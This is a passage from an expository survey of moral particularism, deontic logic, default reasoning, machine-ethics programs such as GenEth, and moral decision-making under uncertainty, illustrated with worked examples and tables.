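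Dancy's other reply is that if holism is true, any principles that happened to fit would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being non-malicious pleasure, it is no accident that sadistic pleasures are not good. Väyrynen gives an example of how such an explanation might work. Perhaps inequality is bad when it is unfair. It would then not be bad when some people have less through their own choice, and the same fact would explain both the rule and the exception.

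Holism thus leaves open whether a finite set of principles can state every exception. Dancy thinks there is "no limit to the number of properties which can on occasion be important". Margaret Little, another particularist, says that even shoelace colour or the change from Tuesday to Wednesday can matter in a rich enough story. But McKeever and Ridge point out that a utilitarian can agree, because shoelace colour can affect people's happiness, and so can a Kantian, because you might have promised to wear red laces. A short principle covers the example in both cases, so shoelace colour would threaten generalism only if it mattered in its own right.

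Some generalists argue that the list of reasons, enablers and undercutters must be finite because we have moral knowledge. We know that you should rescue the child. If any of endlessly many unrelated facts could have cancelled the reason to do so, we could never have checked them all. Mark Schroeder replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that we regularly gain knowledge in other areas without principles. You can know that your train leaves at six without listing everything that might stop it, though how people manage to ignore so much is a puzzle related to the frame problem. The argument from knowledge makes it likely that ordinary moral cases follow a manageable pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern extends to every possible case.

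### Learning from a finite number of cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reach a stronger conclusion from the way people learn moral words. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, begins with a case much like the pond. You hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. You learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and decide it was right. Then you learn that many more people died as a result, and decide it was wrong after all.

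Each change of mind responds to a plain fact. Nobody has met every combination of such facts, yet people apply "right" to new combinations with some success. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that right acts must share a feature that can be described in non-moral terms, because otherwise learners would have nothing to pick up from a finite number of examples. A statement that everything with this feature is right would be a moral principle.

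The common feature may be complicated. Wittgenstein held that no single property unites all games. Suppose the first and second of four games share property F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four share the property of having F1 or F2 or F3, and that a learner could pick up such a pattern.

Tsu (2012) collects several objections in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. Jay Garfield argues that a pattern must be fairly short and clear for people to learn it, so it is odd that nobody has produced a convincing one. His argument is weaker than it looks, because people follow the grammar of their language without being able to state it. Dancy appeals to experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in which subjects were slower to classify penguins than robins as birds. He infers that people learn the properties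 of typical examples rather than a property that all the examples share. Tsu adds John Horty's account of reasoning with defaults, which are rules such as "birds fly" that hold unless something defeats them.

Rosch's findings help particularists less than Dancy suggests. If an act counts as right when it is similar enough to typical right acts, then "similar enough to these examples" is itself a pattern. That pattern can be stated in finite terms if there are finitely many examples and someone can specify how to measure similarity.

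Tsu takes a more radical alternative from McDowell's later work. However many things we list that a moral word applies to, there may be no non-moral description that fits exactly those things. People learn to use the word by coming to share the interests and feelings of those who already use it. In Tsu's example, an elderly man dances in colourful clothes before his aged parents, and a Chinese observer sees filial piety. A stranger could watch many such performances, and even notice what they have in common, without understanding why the term applies. There may still be a pattern, but stating it would require words such as "respect", which themselves need moral understanding.

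This reply shows that learning doesn't prove the existence of a principle in non-moral terms, but it leaves open whether some non-moral description fits what people do. Human brains are finite, so a sufficiently complete physical description of someone's brain and surroundings would presumably determine which acts that person would call right. McDowell himself allows that physiology might support predictions of behaviour. But such a description would capture the person's judgments, including the mistaken ones, while Jackson, Pettit and Smith want a principle about what is right.

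Tsu also points to jade. People apply the word consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. Tsu concludes that people can apply a word consistently to things with no interesting property in common, and dismisses "jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial kind of unity. But a jeweller could sort stones correctly with that two-item list, even though it doesn't explain why people group the minerals together. So even if right acts share no single non-moral property, a finite list might still be enough to identify them.

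### No code, no finite code, no usable code

People who say that morality is uncodifiable may mean that no code exists, that every complete code is infinitely long, or that nobody could learn or use one.

The bare claim that no code of any kind exists conflicts with supervenience, the principle that there can be no moral difference without some other difference. Most particularists accept it. If rescuing the child was right, then any act exactly like it in every non-moral respect, in a world exactly like ours, is right as well. Write out the complete description of that act and its world, and call it N1. Do the same for every other possible right act, and you get a statement that is true in every possible case:

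An act is right if and only if it fits N1 or N2 or N3, and so on.

Nobody could use a list that pairs each complete description with a verdict. Each description includes facts such as whether the act took place east of Hollywood (Väyrynen's example), and applies only to an exact duplicate. The list may be infinite, and you would need to know which acts are right before you could compile it. It also explains nothing, because it doesn't separate relevant facts, such as the child's danger, from irrelevant ones, such as the colour of your coat. Supervenience gives no reason to expect a pattern, because it would hold even if a coin toss had settled the verdict for each complete description, provided that duplicates always got the same verdict. Both sides generally agree that such a list doesn't contain moral principles.

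Many particularists make the narrower claim that no finite code is complete. Selim Berker's teaching handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) defines particularism as the view that there are no "substantial, finite, exceptionless moral principles". The word "substantial" excludes trivial principles such as "an act is wrong if it is not permissible". Richard Holton thinks that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all.

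Berker himself raises a difficulty for this view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that particularists must deny that any finitely stated function can take all the reasons in a situation, with the side each is on, and give the overall verdict. But then it is unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of an act, since there is no general account of how counting in favour affects the verdict. Particularists can reply that we understand the phrase from cases, as McDowell thinks we understand much else. Whether a finite code exists remains open, since holism doesn't rule one out and the argument from learning doesn't prove that there is one.

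Whether a code covers every exception is a separate question from whether people could use it. A code can be as short as the utilitarian principle and still be too hard to apply, and an incomplete code can be very useful. Väyrynen observes that "killing is wrong except in self-defence" is reliable in the actual world, even if it would fail in some imaginary one. Particularists such as David McNaughton think that principles tend to hinder good judgement, because people who rely on them overlook features that their principles don't mention. They would rather we used past cases as a guide to what might matter in a new one. Väyrynen worries that this is too little guidance for people who are still learning, since they can know that pain has often been bad without knowing whether it is bad this time.

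Tsu takes an extreme position in *Can Morality Be Codified*. After rejecting four types of principlism, he concludes that no true and coherent set of principles codifies morality, and he distinguishes this view from those of McDowell, Dancy and Little. His later defence of particularism is more limited, aiming only to show that Jackson, Pettit and Smith haven't refuted the view that right acts have no non-moral feature in common.

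### Extending a code case by case

Tsu uses "principlist" for anyone who thinks that principles codify morality. In medical ethics, "principlism" usually means the approach of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (8th edition, 2019), which relies on four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Like Ross's duties, these can conflict. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life, respect for her autonomy favours withholding it, while doing good favours giving it.

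In 1990, Henry Richardson proposed handling such conflicts by specification, which means narrowing a principle by adding details about who, when and how. "Respect patients' choices" might become "respect a refusal of treatment by an adult who understands the consequences". If a later patient understands the consequences but her family is pressuring her, the hospital can add another clause. The code is finite at every stage, and nobody has to claim that it is complete.

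But the hospital could also have written "respect a refusal of treatment unless the treatment would save the patient's life". This removes the conflict just as well but gives the opposite verdict, and neither of the original principles determines which version to adopt. Richardson's test is whether the new norm coheres with the rest of what we accept. Applying this test takes the kind of judgement McDowell describes. However, people can exercise that judgement in advance, with time to argue, and ward staff can then follow the resulting norm.

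## Can logics built for exceptions handle moral conflict?

Under Richardson's method, a hospital rewrites its norm whenever it meets a new exception. Some logicians prefer to keep each norm short and write separate rules for when one norm gives way to another, partly because an older logic of duty handles conflict badly.

### The standard logic of "ought"

Standard deontic logic adds a symbol O to ordinary logic, read as "it ought to be the case that". On one reading, O(rescue) is true if you rescue a child in every ideal world, where an ideal world is one in which everything is as it ought to be. It follows that if you ought to do A, and A entails B, you ought to do B, and that if you ought to do A and ought to do B, you ought to do both. A further axiom, listed as "No Conflicts" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, prevents O(A) and O(not A) from both being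 true by guaranteeing that there is at least one ideal world.

Suppose that at the pond you ought to meet your friend and also ought to rescue the child. Meeting your friend entails not rescuing the child, so you ought to rescue her and ought not to, which contradicts the axiom. Dropping the axiom is worse, because you then ought to both rescue her and not rescue her, which is impossible. An impossibility entails everything, so you ought to do everything, including drowning the child. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this "deontic explosion".

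An obvious repair is to combine duties only when they are consistent with each other. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, show that this isn't enough. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to:

1. Meeting Sam entails meeting him or throwing him into a canal. So you ought to meet Sam or throw him into a canal.
2. You could do that without meeting Sam for a drink, by throwing him in. So it is consistent with your duty not to meet him, and you ought to satisfy both.
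3. The only way to satisfy both is to throw Sam into a canal. So you ought to throw Sam into a canal.

The principles behind this argument are hard to give up, because they also produce sensible conclusions. If Smith's country requires her to join the army or do alternative service, and her religion requires her not to join the army, the same steps show that she ought to do alternative service.

Many philosophers avoid the problem by denying that duties ever really conflict. Nair and Horty point out that nobody can deny that reasons conflict. If you promised Sam that you would meet him and promised Melissa that you wouldn't, you have a reason on each side, and the same argument gives you a reason to throw Sam into the canal. A logic for pro tanto reasons has to allow conflict, since the concept is meant to describe reasons that can conflict.

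### Chisholm's four sentences

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm found another failure in 1963. It concerns duties that arise when someone neglects another duty:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

All four could easily be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. In standard deontic logic they become:

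1. O(go)
2. O(if go, then tell)
3. If not go, then O(not tell)
4. Not go

By sentence 1, Jones goes in every ideal world, and by sentence 2, he tells his neighbours in every ideal world where he goes. Together these imply O(tell). But sentences 3 and 4 imply O(not tell), so the axiom against conflicts makes the whole set contradictory.

We can remove the contradiction by rewriting sentence 2 or sentence 3, but the rewritten sentence then adds nothing to the others. If we rewrite sentence 2 as "if go, then O(tell)", it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, because in ordinary logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. If we rewrite sentence 3 as O(if not go, then not tell), it follows from sentence 1.

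The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a version in which you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday. If you don't help her, you ought to apologise when you see her on Saturday. Even without the axiom against conflicts, the standard logic implies that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

In 2002, José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed using two symbols for "ought", one for ideal duties and one for actual duties. Ideally you ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but once you have decided to break it, you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here. Both are ordinary duties that apply at different times. That is plausible for the promise, but timing helps less when both duties concern the same moment, as in James Forrester's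 example that you ought not to murder anyone, but if you do, you ought to do it gently.

### Default rules and priorities

In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it can. If you are told that Tweety is a bird, you conclude that Tweety flies, and you withdraw that conclusion when you learn that Tweety is a penguin. In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter devised default logic to represent such reasoning. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) turned it into a theory of reasons, which he later expanded into a book with the same title.

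The theory has three ingredients, which for the pond are:

- **Background facts:** you promised to meet your friend, a child is drowning, and you cannot both meet your friend and rescue the child.
- **Default rules:** the promise rule, "if you promised to meet someone, meet them", and the rescue rule, "if a child is drowning, rescue the child".
- **A priority order:** the rescue rule ranks above the promise rule.

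A scenario is a set of default rules that you might rely on. Relative to a scenario, a rule can have three statuses:

- It is *triggered* if its "if" part follows from the background facts and the conclusions of the rules in the scenario.
- It is *conflicted* if those facts and conclusions imply that its own conclusion is false.
- It is *defeated* if some triggered rule of higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, rules out its own.

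An acceptable scenario contains exactly those rules that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. (Horty adds a condition to stop rules from supporting each other in a circle, which makes no difference here.) Two rules give four scenarios to check:

| Scenario | Rules that pass the test | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | Rescue rule | No, it omits the rescue rule |
| Promise rule only | None: the promise rule is defeated, the rescue rule conflicted | No |
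| Rescue rule only | Rescue rule | Yes |
| Both rules | None: their conclusions can't both be true, so both are conflicted | No |

Only the rescue rule survives, so you ought to rescue the child. The promise rule is still triggered, and Horty treats the "if" part of a triggered rule as a reason. The model therefore shows that your promise gave you a reason to keep it, which the verdict alone would not show.

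Now suppose your friend phones to release you from the promise. We add this to the background facts, along with the release rule "if the other person releases you, set the promise rule aside". Under Horty's full definition of "triggered", a rule isn't triggered if the scenario implies that it should be set aside. The only acceptable scenario now contains the rescue rule and the release rule. The promise rule isn't triggered, so your promise is no longer a reason.

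The verdict at the pond is the same with or without the call, but the call matters if the child climbs out unaided. If your friend hasn't phoned, nothing now defeats the promise rule, and you ought to hurry to the meeting. If your friend has phoned, the promise rule remains set aside, and you can go home. The call is an undercutter, and it can itself be undercut. If you discover that the caller was a prankster, a further rule can set aside the release rule, and the promise counts again.

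Default logic also yields sensible advice for Jones. Suppose the rules are that he goes, that he tells his neighbours if he goes, and that he doesn't tell them if he doesn't go. If he stays at home, the first rule is conflicted, the second isn't triggered, and the third implies that he ought not to tell them. There is no contradiction, but the conclusions no longer include the duty to go. That duty remains only as a triggered rule, so anyone who wants to use the logic to show that Jones did wrong has to add a way of saying so.

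### An answer to Dancy

Horty applies this machinery to Dancy's argument from holism to particularism. We can write Dancy's example of the drug that swaps red and blue as three rules:

- If something looks red, it is red.
- If something looks red and you have taken the drug, it is blue.
- If you have taken the drug, set aside the rule that things that look red are red.

Once you have taken the drug, these three rules together turn the red appearance from a reason to think the object is red into a reason to think it isn't. Yet all three are general, so holism doesn't show that moral thought can do without general rules.

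McKeever and Ridge reached the same conclusion by writing exceptions into a principle. Horty's version has a practical advantage, because a new exception can be added as a new rule without changing the old one. But other drugs, coloured lamps and tinted glasses will each need a rule, and neither approach guarantees that the list of exceptions ever ends.

### When the priorities run out

Two rules can conflict without either ranking higher. Nair and Horty describe someone who has carelessly promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins, who would be equally disappointed by a broken promise. They also recall Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn in wartime between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. His reasons for each seem too different to compare.

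If neither promise to the twins takes priority, there are two acceptable scenarios, one for each dinner. Thomason (2012), reviewing Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, describes two ways to derive duties from them. A "credulous" reasoner accepts every duty that at least one scenario supports, and so concludes that you ought to dine with each twin, which is a moral dilemma. This doesn't imply that you ought to do everything, because the reasoner can't combine conclusions from different scenarios. A "sceptical" reasoner accepts only what all the scenarios support, and so concludes that you ought to dine with one twin or the other, which isn't a dilemma.

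Horty regards both approaches as workable, but Thomason doubts that either tells an agent what to do. An agent told to dine with "one or the other" must still pick one, and what several sensible plans have in common may not itself be a plan. A theory of action therefore needs an account of how to choose among acceptable scenarios.

Thomason also notes that more cautious reasoning can lead to more conclusions. If the line was so bad that you refuse to rely on your friend's call, the release rule doesn't apply, and you are still bound by a promise that a more trusting person would consider cancelled.

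### Reasons that add up

A ranking of rules also has trouble with reasons that are weak separately but strong together. In an example from Nair and Horty, Max is invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. The inconvenience outweighs the pleasure of seeing either his aunt Olive or his aunt Petunia alone, but both will be there, and together they make the trip worthwhile. If the rule about inconvenience ranks above each of the rules about aunts, it defeats both and Max stays at home.

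We can add a rule for seeing both aunts and rank it above the inconvenience. This gives the right answer, but someone has to supply the new rule and its rank. Ten separate reasons have 1,023 possible combinations, so ranking each by hand soon becomes impractical. We also can't always work out a combination's rank by adding up its members. Two symptoms may each suggest a different disease that drug A treats, but together suggest a third disease for which drug A is wrong. Nair and Horty knew of no successful account of which reasons combine and how strong the result is.

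This is a weakness in a model of moral reasons, because many moral decisions depend on small considerations that add up. Numerical weights easily handle the aunts case but do no better than a ranking on the symptoms case.

### Are moral principles strong enough to be defaults?

Thakral's *Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) objects to treating moral principles as default rules. "Lying is wrong" resembles what linguists call a generic, a statement such as "dogs bark" that is true despite exceptions and doesn't specify how many dogs bark. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1 per cent of ticks do, and reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are.

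Generics can therefore be a poor guide to individual cases. Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus, but you shouldn't conclude from this that Buzzy the mosquito carries it. The inference from "frogs jump" to "Kermit jumps" seems better, but Thakral attributes this to our background knowledge that most frogs jump, which the generic doesn't convey. Likewise, "stealing is wrong" would not by itself justify the belief that a particular theft was wrong.

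Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that claims about what is normal don't imply any definite frequency. How often a default reason holds depends on how the world happens to be, which a theory of reasons shouldn't try to settle. This challenges the defence that we can rely on a principle because conditions are usually normal. Thakral also offers a psychological explanation of why defaults seem natural. Experiments by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues found that people who accept a generic tend to go on to accept the corresponding "all" statement. People may be making the same mistake when they feel entitled to apply a moral principle to any case.

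Thakral is right that a principle can be true and still be unsafe to apply, but this objection is weaker against Horty's rules when they state reasons. "A promise is a reason to keep it" doesn't imply that most promises ought to be kept, and you conclude that you should keep a particular promise only if you find nothing that defeats that reason. But if the list of defeaters leaves out many that matter, the logic will often give the wrong verdict, even if the rules on the list are sound.

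Suppose you made the promise because someone threatened you. If no rule about threats is on the list or follows from the other rules, the promise rule still applies, because in default logic a rule applies unless the listed rules contain or imply something that defeats it.

### What someone has to supply

Besides the rules and their undercutters, a default theory needs a priority order. Nair and Horty list several sources for it. A rule about penguins takes precedence over a rule about birds because it is more specific. A meteorologist's forecast outranks a passer-by's because the meteorologist is more reliable, and a colonel's order outranks a major's because the colonel has more authority. None of these settles the pond case, because a promise isn't a specific kind of emergency and nobody with authority over you has ranked the two.

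People can also argue about priorities, as lawyers do about which of two laws prevails. Horty represents such arguments with default rules that rank other rules, for example "if one rule protects life and another protects convenience, the rule protecting life ranks higher". These ranking rules can also conflict, and then they need priorities of their own. The method can represent an argument for putting the child first, but it has to start from a ranking that a person has already accepted.

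Even the background facts may have to be inferred. The pond case assumes that you can't do both things, but you might have inferred this from the distance and the time of the next bus. Nair and Horty warn that you must settle whether you can do both before weighing the duties. Otherwise you might conclude that you ought to do both, and then infer that both must be possible.

It's also unclear how anyone learns default rules. Thomason observes that we have a good model of how people learn probabilities from evidence, but that a default isn't a probability, not even a very high one. A case that goes against a rule may be an exception or evidence that the rule is false, and Thomason doubts that anybody has a good account of the difference.

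### Learning rules from cases

Inductive logic programming is a way for a computer to find logical rules that fit labelled examples. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) used it to build a program that constructs moral principles from cases on which ethicists agree. One set of cases concerns whether a car should take control from its driver.

For each case, an ethicist names the relevant features, such as staying in lane or respecting the driver's autonomy, scores each option on them, and chooses the better option. The program then subtracts the rejected option's scores from the preferred option's. If a driver leaves the lane to avoid an object, the options differ only on autonomy, where taking control scores −1 and leaving the driver in control scores +1. The ethicist prefers leaving the driver in control, so the case becomes "+2 for autonomy". If a driver keeps drifting out of lane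 with nothing ahead, the ethicist prefers taking control, and the case becomes "+2 for staying in lane, −2 for autonomy".

GenEth starts with a principle that approves every preference. It raises the minimum score required on each feature until the principle no longer approves any preference the ethicist rejected. If this also excludes a preference the ethicist accepted, GenEth adds an alternative clause that covers it. GenEth produced a principle with five clauses from six driving cases. One clause allows the car to stop a driver from speeding unless this would risk greater harm to someone, as when the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital.

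The program also detects contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must correct a verdict, use a finer scale or name a feature that distinguishes the cases. This helps reveal unstated exceptions, provided someone has thought of a case in which they matter.

Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions from four domains. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88 per cent, and a majority never disagreed with it on any question. But 60 per cent of the questions came from the cases used to build the program's principles, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85 per cent. The test shows that the principles reproduce agreed verdicts in narrow domains, but it is weak evidence about new cases.

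Suppose that, in a new case, a car can avoid a child in the road only by leaving its lane. The learned principle ranks driving on above swerving and also swerving above driving on, because one clause ranks options by how well they keep the car in its lane, whatever the harm, and another ranks them by how well they prevent harm. Adding this case and its verdict would repair the fault, and Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle, but the six cases used to learn it did not reveal the fault.

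Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, apply the same technique to a customer-service chatbot, because they think experts can't write rules for every situation in advance. When an answer claims without evidence that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, a trainer marks it as unethical. The program's first rule is that every answer is unethical. After an acceptable answer backed by evidence, it narrows the rule to answers without evidence. Later examples lead it to add a rule against spreading false beliefs. Dyoub and colleagues tried this only on a small set of examples and chose in advance the three features the rules could mention.

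Both programs avoid Thomason's question about exceptions by requiring the rules to fit every verdict. So if an ethicist gets a verdict wrong, the program adds a clause for it, just as it would for a genuine exception. This is the overfitting that Powers found in Kant.

### Reasoning from precedent

Exceptions and priorities can also come from past decisions. Anderson and Anderson describe a program by Bruce McLaren that compares a new problem in engineering ethics with stored cases and predicts which cases and principles are relevant. The program leaves the judgement to the user.

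Courts go further and treat earlier decisions as binding. Horty has developed a formal account of this too, building on work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. In that account, a court deciding a case ranks the reason it relied on above all the reasons on the losing side, and later courts may not contradict that ranking.

A tribunal that judges broken promises might excuse a man who missed dinner with a friend to save a child, because a life was at stake. That decision ranks saving a life above a promise to have dinner. If a woman later misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning swimmer, and nothing else counts against her, the tribunal must excuse her too. But if she had also promised to bring her friend urgently needed medicine, the earlier decision doesn't settle her case, because the man had broken no such promise. The tribunal can then decide either way, and its decision adds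 to the ranking.

This method ranks groups of reasons as they occur in actual cases, so no one has to rank all the reasons in advance or calculate how they add up. But it gives no guidance until some cases have been decided, and an early mistake can bind later judges. It also depends on a list of what may count as a reason. Without one, a tribunal could distinguish the swimmer's case because her rescuer wore a green coat, and no precedent would ever constrain it.

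## Can probability represent moral judgement and moral doubt?

Default rules and precedents start from settled facts, but people often have to decide before the facts are settled. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney describes a case in which you have tickets for a big game this afternoon but vaguely remember promising to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house, and you can't contact her. You are unsure of a fact, whether you made the promise. In a second version, you know that you agreed by text message, but you were in hospital on strong painkillers at the time. Here you know all the facts but still aren't sure whether the promise binds you.

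Probability can represent both doubts, as a credence that you made a promise or as a credence that such a promise is binding. The two uses need separate defences, because finding an old message could settle whether you promised but not whether the promise is binding. Psychologists also use probability to model how people judge, but the models below concern what someone in doubt ought to do.

### Expected value

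When the facts are in doubt, the standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected value. This is calculated like expected utility, by weighting each outcome's value by its probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and Jill can't tell which is which. Suppose a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100:

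- Drug A: 90
- Drug B: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0
- Drug C: (0.5 × −100) + (0.5 × 100) = 0

Jill should prescribe drug A, although she knows one of the other drugs would be better. So "do whatever is most likely to be best" is bad advice, because it ignores how bad the mistakes would be.

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar uses the values to measure how strongly reasons support an outcome, rather than how much happiness it contains, and counts your own act as part of the outcome. Breaking your promise to Petunia can then have negative value in itself, even if she never minds. This is consequentialising with probabilities added, and it has similar limits. One standard axiom requires that a permissible option stay permissible when other options are removed. Sen's polite dinner guest breaks this axiom by accepting the medium slice when a bigger one is available but refusing it once the bigger one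 is gone.

Some duties concern the risk itself. Many deontologists, who think an act can be wrong despite having the best outcome, would say that driving recklessly past a school wrongs the children even if you hit nobody. But in expected value theory, the value of the outcome "nobody was hurt" doesn't depend on how likely it was that somebody would be. We could add "and the driver was reckless" to the outcome, but the more context we put into outcomes, the less the theory rules out.

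Lazar points out that deontologists can't accept the most familiar argument for maximising expected value, which is that it produces the most value in the long run, because they deny that good results always justify the means. Another argument relies on a theorem that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. The numbers in that description summarise the person's preferences, so they may reproduce a deontologist's verdicts but don't supply the reasons for them.

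### Absolute prohibitions

Kant held that one must always keep a promise, and Elizabeth Anscombe that one must never knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever the consequences. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways to apply such a rule when you are unsure whether an act would violate it. If any risk of a violation makes an act wrong, nearly everything is wrong, since almost anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten. If an act is wrong only when it is certain to violate the rule, the rule almost never applies. The third way is to set a threshold, such as allowing punishment when guilt is at least 95 per cent likely.

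Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for probability thresholds. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop a skier only by shooting. Your moral theory tells you to shoot a deliberate killer, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is unaware of the danger. Suppose you may shoot if the skier is at least 95 per cent likely to be a deliberate killer, and each skier is independently 96 per cent likely to be one. Taken separately, each shooting is permitted, but the chance that both skiers are deliberate killers is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 per cent, so shooting both is not.

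If the threshold applies to each shot separately, its verdict depends on how many bullets you use. Suppose you can hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act carries a 7.84 per cent risk of killing someone innocent, so the threshold forbids it, yet it allows you to kill the same two skiers with two bullets. The risk also accumulates over separate shots. After seventeen shots at one skier each, it is slightly more likely than not that you have killed an innocent person.

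One response is to limit the total risk a person may run. Huemer objects that the standard of proof in a trial would then depend on who was on the jury. A new jury might need to be 95 per cent sure of guilt, while a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need to be 99 per cent sure.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggest limiting the risk to each individual instead. Neither skier has more than a 4 per cent chance of being wronged, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Huemer replies with a case in which the limit is 10 per cent. A soldier can end a war in either of two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a missile, killing a million innocent people.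 Nobody in the cities faces a risk above 10 per cent, so the rule permits the missile strike but forbids shooting the man. This seems a decisive objection to using the individual limit alone.

Tarsney defends thresholds by explaining where one could come from. Suppose you may have promised to paint but could go to a game instead. Without a promise, the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than either, and breaking one is worse than either. If the chance that you promised is 50 per cent, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some, so you should paint. At 49 per cent this no longer holds, because the game has a 51 per cent chance of being worth at least 20 and painting only a 49 per cent chance. The threshold isn't arbitrary, because it follows from the ranking of the outcomes. However, 50 per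 cent is far too lenient for a judge who might be sentencing an innocent person, and Tarsney offers it only as a minimum standard that stricter principles could raise.

For the skiers, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately and counting the single bullet as two choices, since you could have spared either skier. But if you could only shoot both or neither, there would be one choice, and the threshold would forbid shooting. Whether you may kill both would depend on whether you could have killed only one. Tarsney accepts this as a drawback of the view.

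In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach uses Dietrich and List's framework to show that if a theory forbids risky acts solely because of their own possible outcomes and probabilities, it can't simultaneously give a verdict on every act, forbid some risks, permit others, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. Absolutists can escape this result by also comparing an act with its alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lee-Stronach has elsewhere put avoiding violations first while ignoring very small risks of them. That approach still has to specify how small a risk must be to be ignored, which was the original difficulty with thresholds.

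*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) offers another repair, which keeps ordinary expected value but limits the total value of lesser goods. Suppose saving lives can never be worth more than 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Then you may never kill someone you know to be innocent, but you may take a risk of nearly 10 per cent of killing an innocent person if enough lives are at stake.

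In the skier case, suppose saving ten people is worth 60 and saving twenty is worth 80. Shooting one skier has an expected value of 60 − (0.04 × 1,000) = 20, and shooting both has an expected value of 80 − (0.08 × 1,000) = 0. Maximising expected value therefore means stopping one avalanche and letting the other happen, although the second ten people have as much to lose as the first. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023) argue more generally in *Absolutism and its Limits* that such limits on lesser values pose "myriad problems".

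Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If killing an innocent person is as bad as failing to save 100 people, a 4 per cent risk of doing so counts as much as four deaths. Each shot saves ten people, so it has a net value of six lives, and the two shots together have a net value of twelve, however many bullets you use. But you may then kill someone you know to be innocent if that would save more than 100 others. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. It does, however, fit Ross's view of duties. Expected value can therefore handle duties that aren't about consequences, but it has serious trouble with duties that nothing can outweigh.

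### Doubt about morality itself

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman deny that moral doubt should affect what you do. They hold that you ought to follow the true moral principles, whether or not you believe them. Harman argues that otherwise moral ignorance would be an excuse. But someone who doesn't know which principles are true still has to decide, and it seems wrong to ignore a substantial chance that an act is atrocious.

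The simplest way to take moral doubt into account is to follow the theory you find most credible. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, gives a case in which this works badly:

| Act | Value on theory 1 (credence 0.51) | Value on theory 2 (credence 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 |
| B | 9 | 9 |
| C | −10 | 10 |

Theory 1 is slightly more credible, so you would choose A, with a 49 per cent chance of doing something terrible. Choosing the act most likely to be best also leads to A. Yet B is almost the best act on both theories.

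MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness instead. An act's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. For each theory, you multiply this by your credence in the theory, then add the results. In Lloyd's case A scores 0.2, B scores 9 and C scores −0.2, so you should choose B.

Suppose you have a credence of 0.9 that eating meat is harmless, which makes a tasty meal worth +1, and a credence of 0.1 that it is a grave wrong, worth −20. The expected choiceworthiness of the meal is:

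(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −20) = −1.1

If a vegetarian meal is worth 0 on both views, you should choose it, even though you think eating meat is probably fine. The vegetarian meal is the better choice once your credence that eating meat is gravely wrong exceeds about 4.8 per cent. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, compares this choice to wearing a seatbelt when you don't expect a crash.

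### Theories without a common scale

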